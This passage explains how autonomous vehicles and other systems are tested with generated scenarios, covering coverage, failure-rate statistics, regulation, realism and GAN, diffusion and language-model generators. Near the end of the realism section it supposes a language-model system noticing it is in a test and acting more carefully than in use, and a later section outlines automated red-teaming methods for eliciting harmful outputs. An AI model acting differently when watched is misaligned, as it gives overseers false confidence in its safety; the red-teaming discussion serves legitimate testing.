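Roads within one cell can also differ in how hard they are for the car. A coarse grid could put the two nearly identical roads from the lane-keeping experiment in the same cell, even though only one is easy for the car. If the tester simulated only the easy road, the cell would still count as covered.

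Generators have the same limit. The kitchen GAN had no tile for a wet floor, so no search of its latent space could have produced one. A generator trained on recordings may fail to reproduce some of what was recorded, and the recordings may also omit conditions in which the system will work. Recall measures only the first kind of omission.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

A tester needs probabilities to claim that little risk remains. Let r be the chance that the system fails a test drawn at random from its real operating conditions. As in RAND's calculation for road miles, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so 300 passes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For large n, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n straight passes is roughly 3/n.

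A 1% limit on the failure rate may be far too high. If each test is a motorway merge and a car merges ten times a day, it would fail once every ten days on average at that rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million passes. The tests also have to be independent, and 300 slight variations on one merge are closer to a single test than to 300.

A related calculation, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the approximate chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 300 tests, the chance is about 2%. A tester who keeps finding new kinds of failure therefore has good reason to think more remain.

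Both calculations apply only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Suppose another driver speeds up to close the gap in one of every 200 real merges, and the tested car always fails when this happens. If a generator never produces such a driver, the car could pass three million generated merges and still fail 0.5% of real ones.

The possible error has a simple upper limit. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the road and the generator give to any set of scenarios. Then

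failure rate on the road ≤ failure rate on generated tests + δ.

If δ were 5%, passing 300 generated tests would limit the failure rate on the road to about 6%, rather than 1%. For a GAN trained on driving data, δ is unknown, and it would have to be below one in a million to support a failure-rate limit of one in a million. With WOGAN, δ is large by design, because the ideal generator samples evenly from the failing tests instead of matching the distribution on the road.

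### Correcting for what the generator prefers

If the tester knows how the generator's choices differ from the road, importance weighting can correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) the probability that the generator produces it. Each test gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · [w(x₁)·fail(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)·fail(xₙ)],

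where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose that dangerous cut-ins make up one scenario in 10,000 on the road but half of the tester's 1,000 simulations. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the car fails 50 of the 500 cut-ins and none of the ordinary tests, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. The raw failure rate of 5% is 5,000 times as high as this estimate. Random sampling from traffic would need about 100,000 tests on average to find one such failure.

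The estimate can be fragile. An ordinary test in this example has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among those 500 tests would raise the estimate from one in 100,000 to about one in 500. Weighting also can't correct for a scenario the generator never produces, because there is no test to weight.

A GAN supplies samples but not q(x), so the tester can't calculate the weights directly. In theory, the tester can get them from the discriminator, because the best possible discriminator outputs D = p/(p + q), which makes D/(1 − D) equal to p/q. If hard braking is three times as common in the recordings as in the generated trajectories, D is 0.75 and the weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. But p here describes how often scenarios occur in the recordings, not on the road, and a real discriminator is likely to be least accurate for rare scenarios, which may include the failures. The ratio also becomes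 wrong once the tester searches the latent space, because the search changes how often each scenario appears.

Normalizing flows are generators that do supply q(x). A flow turns a random vector into an example through a series of reversible steps. To find the probability density of an example, the flow runs the steps backwards to recover the vector, looks up the density of that vector, and divides by the amount that the steps stretch the space around it:

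q(x) = q(z) / |det(∂x/∂z)|.

For instance, a flow might generate the distance to the car ahead as x = 30 + 10z metres, where z comes from a standard normal distribution. This stretches z by a factor of 10, so the density of x is the density of z divided by 10. At 30 metres, z = 0 and the density is 0.399/10, or about 0.040 per metre. At 5 metres, z = −2.5 and the density is about 0.0018 per metre, so this distance is roughly 23 times less likely.

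Because a standard flow is reversible, it needs as many random numbers as there are numbers in its output, whereas the kitchen GAN turned 32 numbers into 150 tiles. The density a flow computes is exact only for its own output. A flow trained on 20,000 recordings containing two dangerous cut-ins would give a precise probability for another one, but that probability could be far from the frequency on the road.

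### What standards and regulators ask about unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a sensor system misreads an unusual scene. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Khan, writing about driver-assistance systems, explains that the aim is an acceptable level of remaining risk from both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Engineers can test the known ones individually. For the unknown ones, Khan lists systematic analysis, dedicated experiments and standard industry practice. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the argument is based on proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones.

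The current edition, published by ISO (2022), has a separate clause on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. A second edition reached the working-draft stage on July 3, 2026, according to ISO (2026). A generator can help turn unknown hazards into known ones, as the terrain search did when it found the platform on which the Cassie robot veered to one side. Showing that few unknown hazards remain requires a separate argument about probability.

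Two other standards deal with scenarios directly. ISO 34502, from 2022, gives guidance on evaluating safety with scenarios, but BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* limits its scope to limited-access highways, which excludes city streets. ISO 34505, which BSI published in June 2025, includes methods for judging how well test cases cover a system's requirements and operating conditions.

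New United Nations rules will make coverage part of official approval. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, likely including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, such as the United States and China, can choose to adopt.

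As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, quotes the regulation's main provisions. Manufacturers must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where the ODD (operational design domain) is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends the system to drive. They must also explain how they use data, expert knowledge and random methods to identify and generate normal, critical and failure situations. Assessors will judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests.

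The manufacturer can apparently choose the numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of the global version set no quantitative performance requirements. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both versions as relying less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring of vehicles in use. A manufacturer could therefore propose a grid of 243 cells where another would use 100,000, and the assessor would have to decide whether the smaller grid was reasonable.

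Officials have proposed ways to make this judgement less arbitrary. In April 2026, the European Commission suggested evaluating coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario type and traffic rules together. According to a footnote reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), none of these is enough alone. Another proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let an authority point out scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests and request more evidence. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning a car to its own list of scenarios.

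The passages on coverage refer to foreseeable conditions, and a manufacturer's targets can't include a hazard that nobody has foreseen. Monitoring after approval may be the first chance to detect such a hazard. The European Commission presented research on warning signs for this monitoring in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The drivers were human, so crashes of automated vehicles may have different warning signs.

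## When is a generated scenario realistic enough to count?

A test can fill an empty cell in a coverage grid and still be worthless because its scenario could never happen or the real car would behave differently in it. Testers call both problems a lack of realism, but a scenario can have only one of them.

An input is valid if it is the kind that the system has to handle. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) counts an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal. An edited picture of a dog can look very unnatural and still be valid if people recognise a dog. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) is stricter and treats cartoon-like images as doubtful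 tests even when the object is identifiable.

Label preservation means that the correct answer for a generated input is still the one the tester assumed. If a generator alters a house number 5 until it looks like a 1, and the network classifies it as a 1, the tester records an error that the network did not make.

In a traffic scenario, the other road users must also behave plausibly. A lorry that stops from 90 kilometres per hour within two metres would have to decelerate at about 16 times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than any brakes can achieve.

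Even a plausible scenario is misleading if the real system behaves differently from the simulated one. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a simulated drone crossed a virtual boundary and then failed to switch to manual control when its pilot commanded it to. The real drone switched immediately when given the same command.

### How people judged generated images

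Riccio and Tonella measured validity and label preservation for five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make changes inside a generative network, such as a GAN, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus describes a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

Each generator started from a 5 or, for photographs, a pizza, and had to produce images that a network misclassified. The researchers collected 100 images per generator for handwritten digits, 100 for house numbers and 20 for photographs. They left DeepJanus out of the photograph test because they found no good way to describe complex pictures as curves.

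Two automated validators judged the images. DAIV is the filter that Dola and colleagues built to show how invalid images inflate neuron coverage. SelfOracle also uses a variational autoencoder, but it rejects the images that this network rebuilds badly after compressing them. The researchers also recruited 220 people online. Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. The averages across the generators were:

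| Images | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71% | 84% | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 70% | 80% | 81% | 38% |
| Photographs | 100% | 100% | 88% | 93% |

The automated validators accepted 84% of the images overall, but fewer were useful tests, because neither validator checks whether the label has changed. In the clearest example, both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers and people considered 90% valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. More than nine in ten of the apparent errors were therefore not the misread 5s the tester had assumed. Across all five generators, a little under a third of the house numbers were both valid and correctly labelled.

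The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They were worst at rejecting photographs that made no sense. People judged 40% of Sinvad's photographs invalid, including some that looked like a patchwork of unrelated parts, but both validators accepted every one. The parts resembled those of real photographs, and the validators could not check whether they formed a coherent whole.

The results have some limits. The researchers excluded images when the two people disagreed about validity, including about 27% of the house numbers, so the remaining images were probably easier to judge. They also tested only one starting category for each set of images, and tested image classifiers rather than driving systems.

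### False alarms and false confidence

Simulation results can be wrong in two ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues call a failure that happens in simulation but not in reality a false alarm, and it can lead engineers to look for a defect that does not exist. False confidence arises when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. This is usually the more serious error, because the fault may reach the road.

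A literature mapping from October 2026 covers 235 studies of the reality gap in tests of driving systems. In 76% of them, researchers tried to reduce the gap, and in the rest they only measured it. The measurements fall into four families: sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The most common concerned sensor data and perception (107 studies) and driving behaviour, such as speed and path (96). Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes, such as collisions. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one family, and three reported all four.

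Measuring several of these matters because a difference between simulation and reality changes a test result only if it changes the car's behaviour enough. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes and stops 60 centimetres short of a pedestrian. If the real car's brakes respond a tenth of a second later, it travels another metre and hits the pedestrian. A GAN could make every frame of the simulation look like a photograph without correcting that delay. If the pedestrian were five metres farther away, the same delay would not change the result.

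Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that even a study that uses several kinds of measurement may not have traced how a difference leads to a verdict, and their data do not show how many studies did. Image scores are also unreliable substitutes for driving results. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) evaluated 13 such scores on two networks that make simulated images look real, and found the scores inconsistent across driving tasks.

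### Repeating simulated tests on real vehicles

The most direct check is to run the same test in simulation and in the real world. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) did this with a small-scale car and two driving programs. One was a neural network that steered using camera images. The other used a laser scanner to find obstacles and planned a path around them.

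The researchers compared real runs with three alternatives. One was a full simulation. Another used the real car but fed it simulated sensor data. The third, called mixed reality, used the real car and its real sensors, with virtual objects added to the sensor data. The numbers of failed runs were:

| Program and course | Real world | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
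|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser program, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The full simulation gave false alarms for the camera network on the difficult course and false confidence in the other two cases. On an easier course, neither program failed in any setting.

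The laser program's real-world failures came from its perception. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the program passed every run in both settings. The simulator's laser data was too clean to expose the problem.

In full simulation, the car's left turns had a radius 45% too small. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed most such errors in the simulated physics, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the difficult course because the images were artificial. More realistic images alone would have left the steering wrong. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every case, but each run needs a physical car, so a tester could not use it to screen thousands of generated scenarios.

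*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared many more tests on a similar small car. Three steering networks each drove a lap under each of 95 combinations of type and strength of image damage, such as blur, fog and noise, in simulation and on a real track. Failures were equally severe in both settings in 58% of the 285 comparisons, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real track. In undamaged conditions, the networks' steering angles had similar distributions in both settings, but the car's position in the lane differed significantly, which a tester who compared only steering would have missed.

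The researchers also found a way to choose which passing tests to repeat. They measured how uncertain each network was in simulation and selected the tests with above-median uncertainty. Repeating these 42 tests on the real track would have exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size car. They built a virtual copy of a test site in California and simulated the car turning right as a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. A test failed if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulations.

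The researchers then repeated seven of these tests at the site with a pedestrian dummy. The two tests that had failed in simulation produced unsafe behaviour in five of eight real runs, including one collision. The five tests that had passed stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

The 62.5% is very uncertain because it comes from only eight runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%. Some differences also arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. More runs would have taken a lot of labor, since about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to complete around 25 runs.

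The 2026 drone study found a similar rate. Its search method, SaFUZZ, randomly varied command timing and flying conditions across 11,160 simulations and found 11 candidate failures. Three were mistakes in the test oracle. The researchers tried six of the others on a real drone, and four happened again, including one in which the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The two that did not recur both involved the virtual boundary, which the simulator modelled poorly. The drone's developers had found only one of the eight genuine faults during 18 months of ordinary testing.

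Simulated failures are therefore useful leads, but they need checking before anyone treats them as faults in the real machine. None of these experiments used scenarios from a GAN, which could add its own errors to the simulator's.

### When unfamiliar scenarios look unrealistic

GAN discriminators and automated validators learn what is normal from past data, so they may reject the rare events that a tester needs, such as a load falling off a lorry.

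A validator can reject every example of a rare, dangerous event while appearing to work well. SelfOracle's user sets the share of ordinary training examples that it may wrongly reject. Suppose a tester sets this limit at 1%, and dangerous cut-ins make up one recording in 10,000. If the validator reconstructs those cut-ins less accurately than anything else, it can reject all of them and reach only a hundredth of the limit. Even the 0.01% limit that Riccio and Tonella chose would allow it to reject every one.

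Their study contains examples of this problem. DeepJanus generated house numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. DAIV rejected all of them and SelfOracle accepted one, but people considered 61% valid. DeepXplore often gave handwritten digits a background that was not completely black. Each validator accepted 35% of these digits, while people accepted 81%.

A tester can also make generated images more recognisable by restricting the search to latent vectors closer to the average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, this raised the share of misread handwritten digits that people accepted from 44% to 80%. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, however, a slightly tighter restriction lowered the share that people accepted. Restricting the search also probably stops it from reaching the more unusual images.

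### Rules, reviewers and competent drivers

Testers can judge a scenario by whether it obeys physical rules, regardless of how common it is. These rules can limit how quickly vehicles brake and turn, and forbid objects from passing through one another. They would exclude the lorry that stops within two metres but allow a falling load, even if no one has ever recorded one. They would also allow absurd behaviour, such as twenty drivers in a row reversing along a motorway. Repair programs, like the one that made the generated kitchens usable, can remove unusual events that are physically possible. For example, a rule that every lane must be clear would remove the fallen load.

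Human reviewers can accept an unfamiliar image that an automated validator would reject. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* uses three measures for human review: whether the original label still applies, how realistic the image looks, and how often reviewers are unsure. Separating these avoids treating an odd-looking but readable image as mislabelled. To reduce the reviewers' work, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combined several image comparisons with active learning, in which a program learns from a limited number of human judgements. Their method, described in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, was at least 12.9% more accurate on average than the alternatives they tested.

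Reviewers may also favour what they have seen before. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), robot engineers found generated failures realistic because they matched failures of real robots. This is good evidence that the simulator was accurate, but it also means the failures were not new to the engineers. One engineer would still have retested them in the real world.

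A tester can instead ask whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash. Suppose a car enters the lane ahead and then holds its speed. If the tested car is closing at speed v, and its driver reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a rate a, avoiding a collision takes a gap of at least

vt + v²/(2a).

If the closing speed is 4 metres per second, the reaction takes one second and the braking rate is 7 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 5.1 metres to avoid a crash. A crash after a cut-in at 6 metres would then count as a failure of the tested car. But if the assumed reaction time is 1.5 seconds, the driver needs about 7.1 metres, and the same crash would be unavoidable. The standard can also be too lenient for a machine, because one that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only about 1.9 metres and should avoid some crashes that a human could not.

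The avoidability test does not penalise a scenario for being new, so it filters rare events better than resemblance to past data does. The collision with the pedestrian dummy would clearly count, because the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, when a competent driver would have waited. But avoidability is not enough on its own. A tester still needs physical rules to check that the scenario could happen, and some real runs to check that the real car would fail in it.

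A system controlled by a language model might also work out that it is in a test and behave differently. If it were more careful in tests than in use, even a scenario with perfect physics and sensor data could give false confidence. A tester could run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results, but this would detect only reactions to the signs the tester thought to change.

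## Have newer generators replaced GANs for this work?

Newer generators have mostly replaced GANs in new research. Diffusion models now produce much of the traffic and imagery for driving tests, and language models write many of the scenarios. Song and colleagues found no study from before 2023 that used either, but together they account for 53 of the 91 studies in their 2025 survey. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 41 studies that synthesise content to narrow the reality gap. Fourteen used diffusion models, for anything from camera images to the movements of several vehicles, and twelve used GANs, mainly to alter camera images. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such counts don't show which method works better.

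### How a diffusion model generates a trajectory

A diffusion model learns to restore examples that noise has spoiled. Training starts with a recorded trajectory, τ⁰, and adds a little random noise many times over, until nothing of the original is recognisable:

τᵏ = √(1 − βₖ) · τᵏ⁻¹ + √βₖ · ε.

Here ε is fresh random noise, and βₖ sets how much of it step k adds. The network receives a trajectory after some number of these steps and is trained to minimise the squared distance between its output and the original recording. To generate a new trajectory, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean trajectory, moves part of the way towards it and repeats, often for 100 steps.

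Diffusion models train without a discriminator. A GAN's generator can fool its discriminator for a while by producing only cut-ins from the right, but a diffusion network that had learned only those would do badly whenever it had to restore a damaged cut-in from the left during training. Maryam and colleagues accordingly list stable training and resistance to mode collapse among the advantages of diffusion models.

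A perfect diffusion model, like a perfect GAN, would reproduce the distribution of its training data, so dangerous cut-ins would be as rare in its output as in the recordings.

### Steering towards a collision

Guidance changes those odds without retraining the model. The engineer writes a function J(τ) that is high for the kind of trajectory the test needs. At each denoising step, the model proposes a bell-shaped distribution for the next version of the trajectory, with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance shifts the mean:

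new mean = μ + Σ · ∇J(τ),

where ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest. Suppose J rises by 1 for every metre that another car moves closer to the tested car, and μ puts the gap at 8 metres. With a variance of 0.5, guidance shortens the gap to 7.5 metres. Near the end of the process, with a variance of 0.01, it shortens the gap by only a centimetre. Most of the push therefore comes while the trajectory is still vague, and the remaining steps can turn the shorter gap into a plausible manoeuvre.

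Xu, Petiushko and colleagues (2025), in *DiffScene*, combined several goals in J. It rises when the other car gets closer to the tested car or hits it, and when the tested car completes less of its route. It falls when the other car strays from a normal driving speed. To get gradients, the researchers trained a separate network to predict J, much like WOGAN's analyzer, using 4,000 trajectories for each type of encounter. DiffScene then generates a trajectory as follows:

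1. Start with random noise.
2. Run one denoising step.
3. Adjust the result several times in the direction that raises the predicted J.
4. Reset the start of the trajectory to the other car's true starting position and speed.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The researchers ran 100 scenarios for each of three encounters at junctions, against three driving agents that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. The agents never crashed in ordinary traffic, but in DiffScene's scenarios they crashed 79% to 87% of the time, depending on the encounter, compared with 68% to 73% for the best rival method. The experiment shows that guided diffusion works, but none of the six rival methods was a GAN, so it doesn't show whether diffusion works better than a GAN.

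The evidence of realism is weaker. DiffScene's paths were closer to ordinary driving than its rivals' were, but "ordinary driving" meant the behaviour of simulated agents, which also supplied the training data. The other car kept within 1 metre per second of normal speed less than half the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the time a car needs to accelerate from a standstill. They also found that more adjustments in step 3 caused more collisions but moved the paths further from ordinary driving, so the engineer has to choose how much realism to give up for more collisions.

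Extra training on DiffScene's scenarios reduced one agent's crash rate on a shared set of test scenarios from 90% to 26%. The best rival method reduced it to 32%.

### Traffic that reacts

DiffScene generates the other car's whole trajectory at once, so that car can't respond to what the tested car does. Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues (2024) had every vehicle replan twice a second in *Controllable Safety-Critical Closed-loop Traffic Simulation via Guided Diffusion*, later published as *Safe-Sim* (2024). Their model learned from 5.5 hours of real driving in two cities. It generates accelerations and turning rates, which a simple formula for vehicle motion converts into positions, so a car can't jump sideways.

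One guidance term draws a chosen vehicle towards the tested car, while others keep that vehicle on its route and away from other traffic. A user can also request a specific speed difference, but the result only roughly matches the request. When Chang and colleagues requested −2, 0 and 2 metres per second, they got averages of 0.90, 1.26 and 1.94, partly because the tested car reacted.

Over six seconds, Chang and colleagues' diffusion model caused a collision in 25% of scenarios. STRIVE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, caused one in 37%. But STRIVE's attacking vehicle left the road in 25% of scenarios, compared with 12% for the diffusion model. When Chang and colleagues let their scenarios run for 12 seconds, the collision rate rose to 38%. They say in their summary that their method causes more collisions than STRIVE, but this is true only if its scenarios run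 for twice as long.

Their measure of realism also has a flaw, as they point out. It compares accelerations with those in recorded traffic, where most cars accelerate gently. With one part of the guidance switched off, vehicles often stopped in the road and covered 12 metres on average instead of 57, yet the realism score improved.

Newer methods of this kind are designed to be faster or easier to control. *RiskFlow* (2026) aims to efficiently generate dangerous traffic that reacts to the tested car. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) let users describe in plain language the dangerous behaviour they want, and a language model then helps steer the diffusion model.

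### The same search with three generators

The fairest comparison of GANs with diffusion models comes from tests of image classifiers. In 2024, Maryam and colleagues used one genetic algorithm to search the latent spaces of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model. The search started from 100 random images per generator and discarded those the classifier already got wrong. It then altered each remaining image's latent vector until the classifier made a mistake or 250 rounds of 25 candidates had passed. Each candidate's score was the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong answer, so a score below zero meant a mistake.

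Two people then looked at each misclassified image, 364 people in all. A failure was useful only if both considered the image valid and it still showed what it was supposed to show. With the larger of two search steps, the numbers of useful failures were:

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion | Time per image, GAN | Time per image, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36 | 42 | 12 | 0.7 ms | 961 ms |
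| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 15 | 4 | 1.8 ms | 1,213 ms |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 | 5 | 37 | 1.7 ms | 1,903 ms |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 | 23 | 46 | 21 ms | 1,946 ms |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 | 44 | 63 | 21 ms | 1,946 ms |

The GAN did best on simple images and the diffusion model on complicated ones. However, the ranking on simple images depended on the size of the search step. With the smaller step, the diffusion model found 15 useful failures on house numbers and the GAN found 5.

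The diffusion model had also been trained on far more pictures. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from a huge collection, but trained the GANs for digits, house numbers and small photographs from scratch. The earlier training may therefore account for some or all of the diffusion model's advantage on small photographs. It may also explain some of the model's trouble with handwritten digits, since Stable Diffusion had learned from colour pictures and had to adapt to grey ones.

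The GAN's speed makes up for its lower yield if the tester is short of computing time, but not if the tester is short of people to check the images. A rough calculation from the figures for small photographs gives about 15 seconds of generation per useful failure for the GAN and nearly half an hour for the diffusion model. But people had to look at about 14 of the GAN's misclassified images to find one useful failure, compared with two or three of the diffusion model's.

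### What image classifiers can tell us about driving

A street scene is more like a photograph than a handwritten digit, so these results favour diffusion models for testing a car's perception. They are less relevant to generating roads or traffic. Five curvatures are far simpler than any of these images, and there is no large pretrained model of road curvatures for diffusion to build on.

The difference in speed also matters less when each test needs a simulation. A lane-keeping run took more than 20 seconds, so a generator that needed two seconds per road would lengthen each test by less than a tenth. Speed matters a great deal when the generator has to produce every frame the car sees. Twenty seconds of driving at ten frames per second requires 200 images. At the speeds measured for teddy bears and pizzas, the GAN would need about four seconds to generate them and the diffusion model about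 six and a half minutes. Developers have since cut the number of denoising steps sharply, in some cases to one, so the gap is now smaller. Some did this by adding a discriminator, a component of GANs, to the training.

### Language models that write scenarios

A language model generates a scenario as text or code, which a simulator runs. In Text2Scenario, one of the systems Song and colleagues describe, the model reads a written request and picks matching elements from a fixed list of weather, road layouts and road users. It does this several times, and the system keeps the most common answer, which another program turns into a standard scenario file. Other systems return the simulator's error messages to the model so that it can correct its code.

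Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to invent the danger as well. Their method, ScenGE, starts with a harmless description, such as a car driving across a corner. It retrieves relevant entries from a library of 27 traffic rules, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of situation that often precede crashes. The model then generates a description of who will cause the danger, where they will be and what they will do, and this output fills in a template for simulator code. Finally, an optimiser changes the paths of four background vehicles so that they crowd the tested car and block its view.

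Across eight kinds of situation, driving agents crashed in 82% of ScenGE's scenarios. Liu and colleagues report an advantage of 32 percentage points over the average of five other methods, but the strongest of these, ChatScene, reached 75%. Removing any one part of the library lowered ScenGE's rate by only 1.5 to 4.6 points, so most of that rate came from other parts of the method.

The researchers also staged two similar situations 15 times each with a real automated car on a closed road. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 11 of the 15 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos of the simulated scenarios rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility. This is better evidence of realism than most GAN studies offer. But a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is a well-known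 danger, so the tests were realistic but not novel. Liu and colleagues say that the background vehicles in one example prevented the tested car from taking any safe evasive action, so that crash would not count as a failure under the avoidability test.

For generating novel scenarios, a language model has one clear advantage over a GAN trained on recordings. Its training text includes accounts of loads falling off lorries, so it can propose that scenario even if no recording shows it. The simulator still has to model the lorry, the load and the physics of the fall. Zhou and colleagues also warn that scenarios from language models can read well but require vehicles to move in impossible ways, so the movements need checking. *AnchorDrive* (2026) therefore uses a language model to play out the scenario and then a guided diffusion model to regenerate it.

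### World models as simulators

A world model predicts what a car's sensors will show next, given what they have shown so far and what the car does. It can therefore replace both the simulator and the scenario generator. GANs have also been used as world models. DriveGAN, which Song and colleagues include in their survey, learned to generate driving scenes from past driving, with separate controls for the weather and the layout.

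Driving companies have since moved to larger models of other kinds. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced GAIA-1, which generates realistic driving video from text and other inputs. Its 2025 successors, GAIA-2 and GAIA-3, use diffusion. Wayve designed GAIA-3 with evaluation in mind, and it can regenerate a recorded scene as it would look if the car had taken a different path. Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and laser-scanner data, including for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

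This removes one limit on novelty, because nobody has to build a falling load in a simulator before testing with it. But an ordinary simulator calculates the fall from physical laws, while a world model predicts how it would look. If the load passes through the car's bonnet or vanishes when the car swerves, the tester can't trust the test result. Such errors are most likely in situations unlike the training data, and those are the situations the tester wanted the model to generate.

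### Finding varied failures in systems that work in text

Some autonomous systems are AI agents that read and write text, such as a program that handles someone's email. A test scenario for such an agent is a written request or a set of documents, which GANs are poorly suited to producing. Suppose a generator gives the next word a 60% chance of being "send" and a 40% chance of being "delete", and outputs the likelier one. If a training step changes the chances to 59% and 41%, the output is still "send" and the discriminator's score stays the same, so the generator gets no signal that the change was in a useful direction. With images, a slightly different weight gives a slightly different pixel, and the score changes smoothly.

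SeqGAN, which appears in one of the driving studies in Song and colleagues' survey, gets around this by treating the discriminator's score as a reward and learning by trial and error. This training is slow and noisy. Language models already write fluently, so testers only need to steer them towards varied failures. Two methods from 2024 do this with ideas from novelty search.

*Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan and colleagues, applies MAP-Elites to prompts. One axis of its grid is the type of harm, such as fraud, and the other is the style of attack, such as role play. A language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to suit another cell, and the system under test responds to the new prompt. If a second language model judges this response more harmful than the response to that cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces the current one.

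Hong and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead trained a language model to write the prompts. Ordinary training tends to settle on a few prompts that work and repeat them, much like mode collapse, so the team added a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning. A simplified version of the total reward is F + w·N, where F measures how badly the system fails and N measures how new the prompt is. With w at 0.5, a familiar prompt that always succeeds (F = 1, N = 0) earns 1, while a newer one that works less well (F = 0.8, N = 0.6) earns 1.1.

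Both methods mainly measure variety in the prompts, but a hundred differently worded requests might all expose the same weakness. For an agent that can act, a tester could base the grid on what the agent did, such as which files it deleted or whom it emailed.

### Where a GAN still makes sense

A GAN is still a reasonable choice when the generator has to be fast, for example to produce camera frames while a car drives. ScenGE needed about 86 seconds of GPU time per scenario, whereas a small GAN needs a few milliseconds. Speed also helps when the generator must retrain after every test. WOGAN's small networks retrain in a fraction of a second, which would be hard to match with a large pretrained model.

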